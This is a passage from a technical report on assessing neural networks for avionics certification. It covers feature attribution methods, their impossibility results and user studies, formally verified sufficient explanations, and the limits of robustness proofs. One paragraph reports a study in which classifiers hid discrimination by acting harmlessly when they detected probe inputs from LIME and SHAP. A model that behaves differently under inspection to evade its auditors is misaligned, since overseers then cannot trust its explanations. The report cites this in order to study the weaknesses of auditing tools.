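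In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues tried two ways around this with Kind 2, a program that proves properties of conventional control logic. They prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 itself and showed that a developer could instead qualify a small certificate checker. The qualification of Kind 2 was simulated, according to NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC*, so it doesn't show that an authority would accept the package.

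The same approach would suit neural networks, but the existing tools each provide only part of what it needs:

| Tool | Covers rounding in the running network | Protects its own result from rounding | Proof of its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | No | No | No |
| Marabou with the Imandra checker | No | Yes | Core of the checker |
| Dafny certifier (Tobler and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, given two facts about matrices |
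| Murray's certifier | Yes, for standard arithmetic | Yes | No; only the theory |

Murray proved his theory in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Producing the program directly from the Rocq proof, which he names as future work, would make the proof cover the program for small, fully connected networks. The developer would still have to show that the aircraft's processor follows the arithmetic rules in the proof and that the file the tool analysed contains the same network as the inference model.

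## What can feature scores and heat maps tell an assessor?

A proof that an advisory stays the same throughout a box of inputs doesn't show which input features led to it. *Attribution methods* give each feature a score for its contribution to one output. For a camera image, each pixel or patch gets a score, and the scores appear as a coloured *heat map* over the image.

### Explanations for assessors and for operators

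EASA distinguishes two uses of explanations. *Development and post-ops explainability* serves engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. *Operational explainability* serves the person using the system, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer.

Explanations for engineers and authorities should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. EASA mentions heat maps and local approximations only as examples of possible methods for camera systems. It considers explainability impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides, so a developer can't offer heat maps in place of test results.

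EASA asks developers to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. If the weights are frozen, an investigator can later rerun the network on the recorded inputs and calculate feature scores.

An explanation is relevant to operators if it helps them judge whether a decision is appropriate. For example, a system that recommends a diversion airport might show the weather report and fuel estimate it used. The amount of detail depends on the operator's expertise and the time available. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations when a situation is time-critical, so a pilot with seconds to follow a collision advisory might receive the explanation only afterwards.

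An assessor can check an explanation by changing the highest-scoring feature and running the network again. EASA expects applicants to ensure that explanations for operators are valid, but its guidance contains no method for showing this. Vidot and colleagues cite a similar principle, that an explanation should represent how the algorithm actually produced its output. To show that explanations help pilots, a developer needs a trial that compares pilots' decisions with and without them.

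### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output f changes as feature i changes. Training software already calculates gradients, so producing a *gradient map* takes little more time than running the network.

A gradient describes only how the output changes very close to an input. The two-neuron network from the earlier proofs outputs 0.1 for every x above zero, so its gradient at x = 0.5 is zero, even though its output at x = −1 is 0.6.

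Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed *integrated gradients* in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to address this problem. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a completely black image:

1. The program takes many points along the straight line from the baseline to the input.
2. It calculates the gradient at each point and averages the results for each feature.
3. It multiplies each average by the feature's total change from the baseline.

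In symbols, the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline, a property called *completeness*. If there is only one feature, its score is the whole difference. For the two-neuron network at x = 0.5, a baseline of −1 gives a score of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, while a baseline of 0 gives zero. The baseline therefore determines whether x appears to matter, and an assessor should ask the developer to justify the choice.

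### LIME

*LIME*, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only the network's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input:

1. The program makes many altered copies of the input, for example by changing sensor values or hiding patches of an image.
2. It runs the network on every copy.
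3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the network's outputs.
5. It reports the coefficients of the simple model as feature scores.

The result depends on how far the copies spread. For the two-neuron network at x = 0.5, all copies between 0.1 and 0.9 produce the same output, so the fitted slope is zero. Equally weighted copies spread evenly from −1 to 2 produce a slope of about −0.19. Each slope correctly summarises its own set of copies.

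*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, by Baptista, Mishra and colleagues, cites earlier work that traced LIME's instability to three sources: random sampling, the distance of the samples from the input, and differences in the explanation's credibility between data points. A developer who submits LIME scores should therefore repeat the calculation with new random samples and several sampling distances. If the highest-scoring sensor changes from run to run, the scores provide little evidence about that output.

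### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents *SHAP*, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which features could be added. SHAP uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

Let v(S) be the network's average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the program fills in the others from background examples. With n features, the score of feature i is

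φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The last bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose two networks produce an alert score from an intruder's distance and closing speed. The background example is a distant intruder that isn't closing, and the current intruder is near and closing.

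| Features with their current values | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Distance only | 30 | 50 |
| Closing speed only | 20 | 40 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

In network A, distance adds 20 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is 40. Closing speed adds 10 or 50, so its score is 30. In network B, distance always adds 40 and closing speed always adds 30, so both networks have the same SHAP scores.

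The two networks behave differently, however. If the system alerts the crew at 45 or above, network B also alerts them to a near intruder that isn't closing, while network A does not. An assessor who needs evidence that both conditions are necessary can't get it from these SHAP scores, but would get it by running each network four times.

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network form 32 sets, but the 400 inputs of the smallest bearing-life network form about 10¹²⁰, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample.

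The program may also combine current and background values that cannot occur together. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building classifiers that discriminated on real records but switched to a harmless rule when they detected artificial ones. Because LIME and SHAP rely on artificial records, their explanations could hide the discrimination.

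### Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

If a heat map explains a trained network, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of an image classifier with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output.

When the researchers scrambled the network's upper layers, plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses one of the later layers to highlight broad regions. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating gradients, barely changed. They could therefore look convincing even when the network could no longer classify anything.

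A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks could memorise the false labels but had no useful rule for new images. Integrated gradients still produced recognisable outlines of handwritten digits. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero and the white digit tends to stand out. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar pictures. A heat map that outlines a runway is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the runway to reach its answer.

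Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that part of the result came from the method used to compare the maps, which ignored whether scores were positive or negative and included pixels that score zero because of the baseline. After correcting for both, they found no correlation between integrated gradients for trained and random networks. They acknowledged that it was unclear how people looking at the maps would interpret the difference.

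Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised another objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. When only the upper layers are random, strong signals from the intact lower layers still tend to have a large effect on the output. A correct explanation may therefore change only partly, so the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods. Hedström and colleagues responded in 2024 with revised tests that average out noise or measure how much more complex an explanation becomes after complete randomisation.

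These objections weaken the rankings, but developers can still use the test to find maps that are insensitive to the weights. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still give the wrong features high scores.

### What the scores cannot determine

Some failures can't be fixed by calculating the scores more accurately. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a large group of methods, those that are both complete and *linear*. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

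For example, suppose two networks, C and D, each have one input, x. The output of C rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and keeps rising. The output of D is the same at those two points, but it rises to 2 in between and is falling at x = 1. At x = 1, with a baseline of 0, both methods give x a score of 1 in both networks, but a small increase in x raises the output of C and lowers the output of D.

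The theorem covers questions such as whether a small change in a feature would raise the output, or whether the network depends on a feature at all. If the possible networks are varied enough, there are cases where no rule based only on these scores does better than guessing. For example, a rule that detects a behaviour 80 per cent of the time when it is present may also report it 80 per cent of the time when it is absent.

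This is a worst-case result, so SHAP scores may still be informative for some trained networks. A developer could argue that its networks are simple enough for the scores to be informative, but would need separate evidence. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. They show the effect of a sufficiently small change to the input, but not how far that effect extends.

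Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. Without further restrictions, gradients are not informative for differentiable functions, and neither is SHAP for decision trees. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, and argue that their results matter for audits and regulation.

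Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to test whether an estimate of bearing life falls as vibration rises, a developer can raise the vibration value and check the output. If the network is small enough, a monotonicity proof can establish this for a whole region of inputs, which no collection of feature scores can do.

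### Do explanations help people judge a network?

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. In an encouraging experiment from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its answers to 27 graduate students.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
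|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The improvement is large, although no comparison group looked at the same pictures again without explanations. Snow is also a visible and familiar feature, and a subtle change in image noise would be much harder to recognise on a heat map.

Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants predicted a model's output from text or tabular data, before and after seeing explanations. LIME improved their predictions for tabular data by about 11 percentage points, but the researchers found clear benefits in very few other cases. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

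*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that people who are better at predicting a model's output are not necessarily better at correcting its mistakes. In experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see its complete formula, while others saw only its inputs and output. People who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting the model's output. But those who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, probably because they had too much information to process.

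In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied a task closer to an assessor's. Participants acted as quality testers and decided whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale. They saw its answers and heat maps, but failed to identify defective classifiers from the maps and relied mainly on whether the answers looked right.

In a later study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on known artefacts, such as a tag or a blurred background. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see. Some heat maps also highlighted an artefact that the network did not use. Heat maps that highlight no artefact therefore can't show that a network is free of unintended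 behaviour, although showing this is one of EASA's goals for explanations to developers and authorities.

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive to an operator. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on human–AI teams and found that explanations did not significantly change how well the team performed compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. Most participants in such experiments are not trained operators, so a developer would still have to run tests with pilots or maintenance staff on their own tasks.

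### Defects found and explanations produced

Heat maps have nevertheless found defects that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner of many horse pictures. Adding the tag to a picture of a car confirmed this, because the classifier then labelled the car as a horse. In industrial inspection, a system that processes Grad-CAM maps has similarly identified correct classifications that depended on ID tags printed on insulators.

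The confirmation step makes this kind of evidence useful to an assessor. The heat map suggests where to look for a defect, and a test on an altered image confirms it without relying on the heat map. The developer can then correct the data, retrain the network and add the altered images to the test set.

Practitioners report similar successes. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI and certification from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They said explanations had helped them find errors in existing systems, check models for plausibility and understand their data. The study doesn't document the individual errors, and the researchers recruited participants through their own networks, so it can't show how often explanations help people find errors.

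The experts also described common reasons for failure. The intended users didn't understand the explanations or had no time to study them, and teams lacked the expertise to check whether a correlation was real. Some methods gave results that nobody could reproduce. Practitioners often chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, although they knew its reliability had been criticized. Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision, and the user has no obvious way to choose between them.

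Baptista and colleagues applied LIME to a recurrent network, which processes sensor readings in sequence, that estimated the remaining life of turbofan engines from NASA's simulated data. The task resembles the bearing-life estimates in ForMuLA. They concluded that LIME could rank the importance of features both for a single estimate and for the whole network. This shows that LIME can produce explanations for such a network, but not that it found a fault in one. They also cite work by Kundu and Hoque that found inconsistent feature rankings from LIME and SHAP and proposed a score for how far to trust each explanation.

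SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, used a broader idea of explainability, and its tools mostly assess whether a prediction should be trusted. The project's progress report in the EU research database CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, describes checks for inputs unlike the training data, familiar inputs on which the model is unreliable, and images with too little information, such as those with overlapping objects. These checks are close to the confidence and ODD monitoring that EASA also includes under explainability. They can warn an operator about an input, but they don't show which features produced the output.

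The project built three demonstrators:

- **Space:** A network estimates the position and orientation of a satellite during docking. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN*, an account by the company that led this case, reports a live simulation with sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate changes to the model. The diagnostics detected every fault that the team had injected. This is evidence that the monitor detects those faults, but the team did not discover an unknown defect in the network.
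- **Car:** The system detects lanes and objects in a driving simulator, and separate rules control braking and collision warnings. The project's description, SAFEXPLAIN (2025), includes a component that monitors perception and a display of detections and warnings for debugging. It describes what the system produces and reports no defect found with it.
- **Rail:** Ikerlan, a Spanish research centre, led the work on autonomous trains. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) expresses the hope that explanations may help to show authorities that AI-based sensors are properly trained. This was an aim at an early stage and not a result.

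CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* lists among its deliverables an early assessment of how the case studies ran on the project's hardware, but no final assessment of the three demonstrators. The published evidence is therefore stronger for the space monitor's response to planted faults than for any claim that explanations made the networks safer.

The experts Fresz and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether explanations should count towards certification. Some expected explanations to have little effect because the methods are not robust or comprehensive enough for complex applications. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, wanted explanations to be a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Nearly all agreed that nobody can yet measure explainability properly, at least not without user studies.

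Two of the experts also pointed out that certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, and assume that the evidence itself is correct. But a manufacturer can unknowingly submit a wrong heat map, so either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanation is correct or the certifier has to examine how the manufacturer produced it.

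## Can an explanation itself be proved?

Verifiers can prove one kind of explanation, called a *sufficient explanation*. This is a set of input features that, if held at their current values, guarantees the same decision however the other features vary within a stated range. Unlike a LIME or SHAP score, a sufficient explanation is a true-or-false claim about the network.

### Definition and search

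Take an input x with decision c, and a set S of its features. S is a sufficient explanation for a radius ε if

for all x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i: argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x′) = c

This property is local robustness in a box with zero width for every feature in S, so a verifier can check the explanation with an ordinary robustness query. The property is plain local robustness if S is empty, and trivially true if S contains every feature, because the box then contains only x.

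Small sets are therefore the useful ones. A sufficient explanation is *minimal* if it stops being sufficient when any one feature is removed. The usual algorithm finds a minimal explanation as follows:

1. The program fixes every feature at its current value.
2. It frees one feature and asks the verifier whether the decision holds for all permitted values of all the free features.
3. If the verifier proves this, the feature stays free. Otherwise the program fixes it again.
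4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tried every feature once.

The program needs only one pass over the features, because freeing more of them only enlarges the box. If it can't free a feature early on, it can't free it later either. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the program keeps that feature fixed, so the explanation is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

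### One decision, two explanations

Suppose a score is 2a + b − c, each input lies between 0 and 1, and the decision is "yes" if the score is above 0.5. For a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the score is 3. The table shows how low the score can fall when the inputs that aren't fixed vary over their full range.

| Fixed inputs | Lowest score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | No |
| a | 1 | Yes |
| b | 0 | No |
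| c | 0 | No |
| b and c | 1 | Yes |

The decision has two minimal explanations, {a} and {b, c}, and the search order alone determines which one the assessor sees. If the algorithm tries a first, it can free a but then has to keep b and c. If it tries b and c first, it can free both but has to keep a.

A feature outside an explanation can still be important. For example, the input a has the largest weight in the score but isn't in the explanation {b, c}. It is unnecessary only while b and c keep their values.

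Larger problems can have many more explanations. If a network answers "yes" when at least five of ten switches are on, and all ten are on, any five switches form a minimal explanation, so there are 252. Explanations also depend on how far the inputs are allowed to change. If each input in the first example can change by at most 0.5, the score never falls below 1, so the explanation is empty.

Finding the *smallest* explanation is much harder than finding a minimal one. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general networks, a level above NP-complete problems. In the worst case, solving it takes exponentially many verifier queries.

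### VeriX and the taxiing network

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the one-feature-at-a-time algorithm to images, with Marabou as the verifier. It changes each pixel on its own to measure how much the network's score moves, then tries to free the pixels one by one, starting with those that move the score least. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of ten neurons, explanations averaged 181 of the 784 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order.

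They also tested a network for TaxiNet, a taxiing task in which a camera on an aircraft's right wing films the taxiway. The network has hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from a 27 × 54 greyscale image. Because the output is a number, the explanation has to keep the estimate within a tolerance rather than preserve a class.

When the free pixels could change by up to 5 per cent, the explanations mostly followed the centreline and a more distant line. Some also included an empty area at the bottom of the image. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the network having to detect where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present. Their interpretation seems plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

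They also suggest that modest changes, such as brightness varying with the weather, would not compromise taxiing. The proofs don't support this, because a brightness change alters every pixel, including those that the explanation holds fixed.

### Faster methods for images

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which tries to free half the remaining pixels at once and divides the group further only if that fails. It also uses bound propagation to choose a better search order. The average time fell from 439 to 42 seconds for a convolutional digit classifier, and the average explanation shrank from 569 to 356 pixels for a traffic-sign classifier.

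Simplifying the network also saves time. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike and calculate output ranges wide enough to cover the resulting error. Any explanation sufficient for the reduced network is then also sufficient for the original. If a query fails only because of the merging, the program splits some neurons again. The method cut the time by 36 to 56 per cent on three image tasks, but an explanation for a traffic sign still took almost three hours on average.

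*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a study by Airbus and academic partners, presents a method that frees many pixels in one step. In the earlier example, the score is 2.5 above the threshold. Freeing a can lower it by up to 2, and freeing b or c by up to 1 each. The program can therefore free b and c together, which lowers the score by at most 2, but not a and b, which could lower it by up to 3. For a neural network, linear relaxation provides upper bounds on these reductions. FAME limits how many further pixels may vary at once, frees those with the smallest bounds while their total stays below the score's margin above the threshold, and recalculates the bounds.

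The table shows average results. "Range" is the largest permitted change in a free pixel, as a share of the full brightness scale.

| Method | Network | Range | Explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Digits, two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 5% | 181 of 784 pixels | 175 s |
| VeriX | Traffic signs, two small convolutional layers and 20 neurons | 0.5% | 357 of 1,024 | 854 s |
| VeriX+ | Traffic signs, similar size | 1% | 338 of 1,024 | 185 s |
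| FAME | Same network as VeriX+ | 1% | 322 of 1,024 | 7.4 s |
| FAME | ResNet-2B (photographs), five convolutional layers | 2/255 | about 550 or 780 of 1,024 | 32 min for the main stage |

On the traffic-sign network, FAME was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and its explanations were slightly smaller, although nobody had proved them minimal. But on a fully connected traffic-sign network, its explanations were larger than those of VeriX+. For ResNet-2B, exact methods ran out of time or memory. Boumazouza and colleagues report that FAME's main stage freed 476 pixels on average and the full procedure freed 241, but they do not explain why the second figure is lower. In either case, more than half the image remains in the explanation.

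Reusing work between similar queries may help here too. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies this idea to explanations for traffic signs, where the queries differ only in which pixels are fixed.

### Smallest explanations for text and tables

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) looks for the smallest explanation instead of any minimal one. Its networks have up to 20,000 parameters and classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. Each word is one feature, represented by five numbers. A free word can take any value in a box around the words closest to it in meaning.

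One of their two algorithms learns from counterexamples. Every sufficient explanation has to contain at least one of the features that a counterexample changed, because otherwise it would permit that counterexample. The program therefore proposes the smallest set that includes a feature from every counterexample found so far. In the example with a, b and c, it might go through these steps:

1. With nothing fixed, the verifier finds a counterexample that changes all three inputs.
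2. The program proposes {b}. The verifier finds a counterexample that changes a and c.
3. The program proposes {c}. The verifier finds a counterexample that changes a and b.
4. Only {a} now covers all three counterexamples with one feature. The verifier proves that it is sufficient.

Computing an explanation takes much longer when the input is allowed to vary more. In tests that let each number representing a word vary by a fixed amount, raising that amount from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the faster algorithm's typical time from 8 seconds to 42 minutes. The typical explanation length grew from 5 to 7.5 words.

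A developer can avoid much of this computation by choosing a *neural additive model*, which adds up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each input. The verifier can calculate how far each small network could lower the score. The program then fixes inputs, starting with those that have the largest possible drops, until the remaining inputs cannot change the decision. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports smallest explanations of 4 inputs on average for breast cancer data, found in 36 seconds. The usual algorithm took 635 seconds and kept about 17 inputs.

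Additive models can't represent interactions, such as a temperature that matters only at high load. Refaeli and colleagues prove that allowing interactions among even a small, fixed number of inputs makes the general problem as hard as before. But if the interacting inputs form small separate groups, smallest explanations are still practical to compute. On a German credit dataset, these explanations contained 31 per cent of the features, compared with 55 to 66 per cent for the usual algorithm, and took about 3.5 minutes to compute. Networks that read a few sensors could use the same design, but the developer has to choose it before training.

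### What an assessor can do with one

Unlike a heat map, a sufficient explanation has a guarantee that is exact for the network and doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a set of scores. But the guarantee is narrow. In the FAME result for traffic signs, 322 pixels have to keep exactly the same values and the rest can change by 1 per cent, or about two steps on an 8-bit camera, so the proof doesn't cover the same sign in front of a different background. A wider range would make the guarantee more informative, but it usually also makes the explanation larger. La Malfa and colleagues describe a film review whose smallest explanation is already the entire text at a range of 0.1.

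Explanations of several hundred pixels are also hard to read. An assessor would judge by eye whether the pattern makes sense, which can lead to the same human errors found in studies of heat maps. The proof doesn't show whether the features are the right ones either. For the horse classifier described earlier, a verifier might correctly prove that the photographer's tag is sufficient for the classification.

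A supplier can also influence the explanation by choosing the search order. A program that tries to free the background first will tend to produce an explanation concentrated on the runway, even if another minimal explanation lies largely in the background. An assessor should therefore ask how the supplier chose the order, and could request a second explanation with the order reversed.

A more direct check avoids this problem because its answer doesn't depend on a search order. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only certain protected words can alter it. The verifier can test this with one query that fixes all the other words and lets the protected ones vary. The researchers found film reviews for which every sufficient explanation included a proper name. For a taxiing network, an assessor could specify in advance that the pixels showing the taxiway should be enough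 to determine the output, then fix those pixels and let the rest vary. Someone still has to decide which features to test, and each answer covers only one image and one range.

Explanation size can also point to doubtful cases. In tests of VeriX+ on a digit classifier, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for wrong ones. With another digit classifier, ranking images by explanation size alone placed an unrelated photograph above a real digit 93 per cent of the time. This is an easy test, since photographs look nothing like digits. At tens of seconds per image, the method is too slow for use in flight, but a developer could use it to select test images for review.

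### Allowing exceptions, or using larger features

Explanations get smaller if they can tolerate some exceptions. A *probabilistic explanation* requires only that

P(decision stays the same | features in S fixed) ≥ 1 − δ

for a small δ and a stated distribution of the free features. In the example, suppose the free inputs are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Fixing b alone then preserves the "yes" in 93.75 per cent of cases, and so does fixing c alone. With δ = 0.1, the explanation {b, c} therefore shrinks to a single input. But a, b and c are now each sufficient on their own, so the decision has three minimal explanations instead of two.

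The probability also gives no assurance about the worst case. Anchors, a widely used method from 2018, samples altered inputs to find features that nearly always preserve the decision. In one of La Malfa and colleagues' tests, its explanations preserved the decision in 99.6 per cent of sampled cases on average, but only 12.5 per cent of the explanations were provably sufficient when the other words could vary within their boxes. Bassan and colleagues found that at most 25 per cent of Anchors' explanations for images were sufficient. An assessor could still accept a probabilistic explanation if rare exceptions are tolerable and the sampled inputs resemble those in operation.

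A proof can also start from a sampled explanation. La Malfa and colleagues' method can keep the words that Anchors selected and add the fewest others needed to make the set provably sufficient.

The other way to get shorter explanations is to use larger features. Treating a word as one feature instead of five numbers already does this, and an image program could fix or free whole regions. The result depends on how the program divides the image. In one example from Wu and colleagues, strong background light distorted the regions in a picture of a traffic sign, so the explanation from Anchors included an area outside the sign.

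Features could also be concepts, such as the aircraft's position or the presence of a centreline. A verifier then needs an exact description of how each concept changes the pixels. The taxiing benchmark with an image generator, described earlier, has such a description and only four inputs. An explanation could contain at most four features, so an assessor could read it easily, but the generator's limits would apply here too.

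## What does a robustness guarantee leave unproved?

A proof of local robustness establishes that a network's decision stays the same throughout a box around one input. To conclude that the component is safe, an assessor also has to know whether the decision is right, what happens outside the box, and whether the box contains the disturbances that occur in service. The assessor must also know how a series of decisions affects the aircraft, what happens outside the operational design domain (ODD), and whether anyone might tamper with the inputs. Developers can answer each of these questions in part, usually with a different kind of evidence. All of the answers also depend on the proof holding for the deployed software.

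### A steady answer can be wrong

The easiest way to make a network robust is to make it ignore its input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 75 per cent for every input. Randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5 would give every input a certified radius of about 0.34, although the classifier can't tell objects apart.

Certified accuracy avoids this problem because wrong answers don't count towards it. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that certified accuracy is a lower limit on average accuracy under any permitted change. One network described earlier had a certified accuracy of 66 per cent on 10,000 small photographs, for pixel changes of up to 2/255. Allowing for sampling error, it should classify at least about 65 per cent of similar images correctly under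 any change within that limit.

The theorem assumes that the right answer doesn't change inside the box, which is false near a boundary in the requirements. Suppose a system has to alert the crew to any intruder within 10,000 feet, and the distance sensor has an error of ±50 feet. For a measured distance of 10,020 feet, the box runs from 9,970 to 10,070 feet, so the right answer changes inside it. A robust network gives the same answer throughout the box, so it must be wrong in part of it, and a perfect network would fail the robustness test.

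In such cases, a developer can prove a weaker property that excludes only the dangerous mistakes. Grese and Pasareanu call this *targeted robustness* in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*. In their example, a network classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast, and the proof shows that no input near a "fast" one receives the label "slow". For collision avoidance, a developer could allow the advisory to switch between "weak left" and "strong left" but not to either right turn.

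### How much of the domain the boxes cover

Consider a network with five inputs and a proof for a box of ±1 per cent of each input's range. The box spans 2 per cent of each range, so its share of the domain is

0.02⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹

or about three billionths. A million such boxes cover at most 0.32 per cent of the domain, and less if they overlap.

Covering the whole domain takes 50⁵ boxes, or about 313 million. At a tenth of a second per proof, one processor would need a year and 1,000 processors about nine hours, so complete coverage is feasible for an important component with five inputs. Complete coverage is impossible for the smallest bearing-life network, which has 400 inputs, because one box of the same relative size would fill about one part in 10⁶⁸⁰ of the network's domain.

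Some methods prove properties of much larger regions. Grese and Pasareanu describe a tool that groups nearby data points with the same label and verifies a region around the centre of each group. Other tools analyse the whole domain at once, but only for small networks. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) verified networks with up to 270 ReLU neurons this way.

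The proved regions' share of the input volume can also differ from their share of real encounters. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) therefore combines robustness evidence with the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose a developer has proved the advisory correct in regions that contain 95 per cent of encounters, and tests show a failure rate of at most 1 per cent in the rest. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.05 per cent. However, the profile is an estimate, and it is least reliable for rare encounters, which may be the most dangerous.

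Failed proofs need the same weighting. Marzari and colleagues point out that a verifier rejects a whole region if a single input in it violates the property, whether that input is isolated or part of a large unsafe area.

### Whether the proved changes are the ones that matter

The input box that is easiest to verify may leave out the disturbances that cause accidents. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, contrasts the small bounded changes in most robustness research with rain, fog and physical alterations to a scene. The mismatch is worst for proofs about images, but it also affects those about numerical inputs. If two aircraft approach head-on at 200 feet per second each and the position data arrive one second late, the distance is wrong by 400 feet, eight times the ±50 feet covered by the earlier HCAS box.

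A developer can instead start from the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD allows message delays of up to one second, the developer can make the delay an input to the verification query and use the aircraft's motion to determine how distance and bearing change with it. The proof then covers the effects of these delays without including thousands of impossible combinations of distance and bearing. Mangal and colleagues make a similar argument about image rotations.

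This approach needs a formula for each disturbance. Nobody has one for "any scene that a person would consider the same", and Mangal and colleagues doubt that a formal definition is possible. A second network could judge whether two scenes are similar, but it could also be wrong, so a proof that relied on it would be unsound.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

A wrong advisory may do no harm if the system corrects it a second later, while a series of acceptable advisories can lead to a collision. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and the network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. Every advisory meets the requirement to turn, and either turn might avoid the intruder if the aircraft held it, but alternating between them keeps the aircraft almost on its original course.

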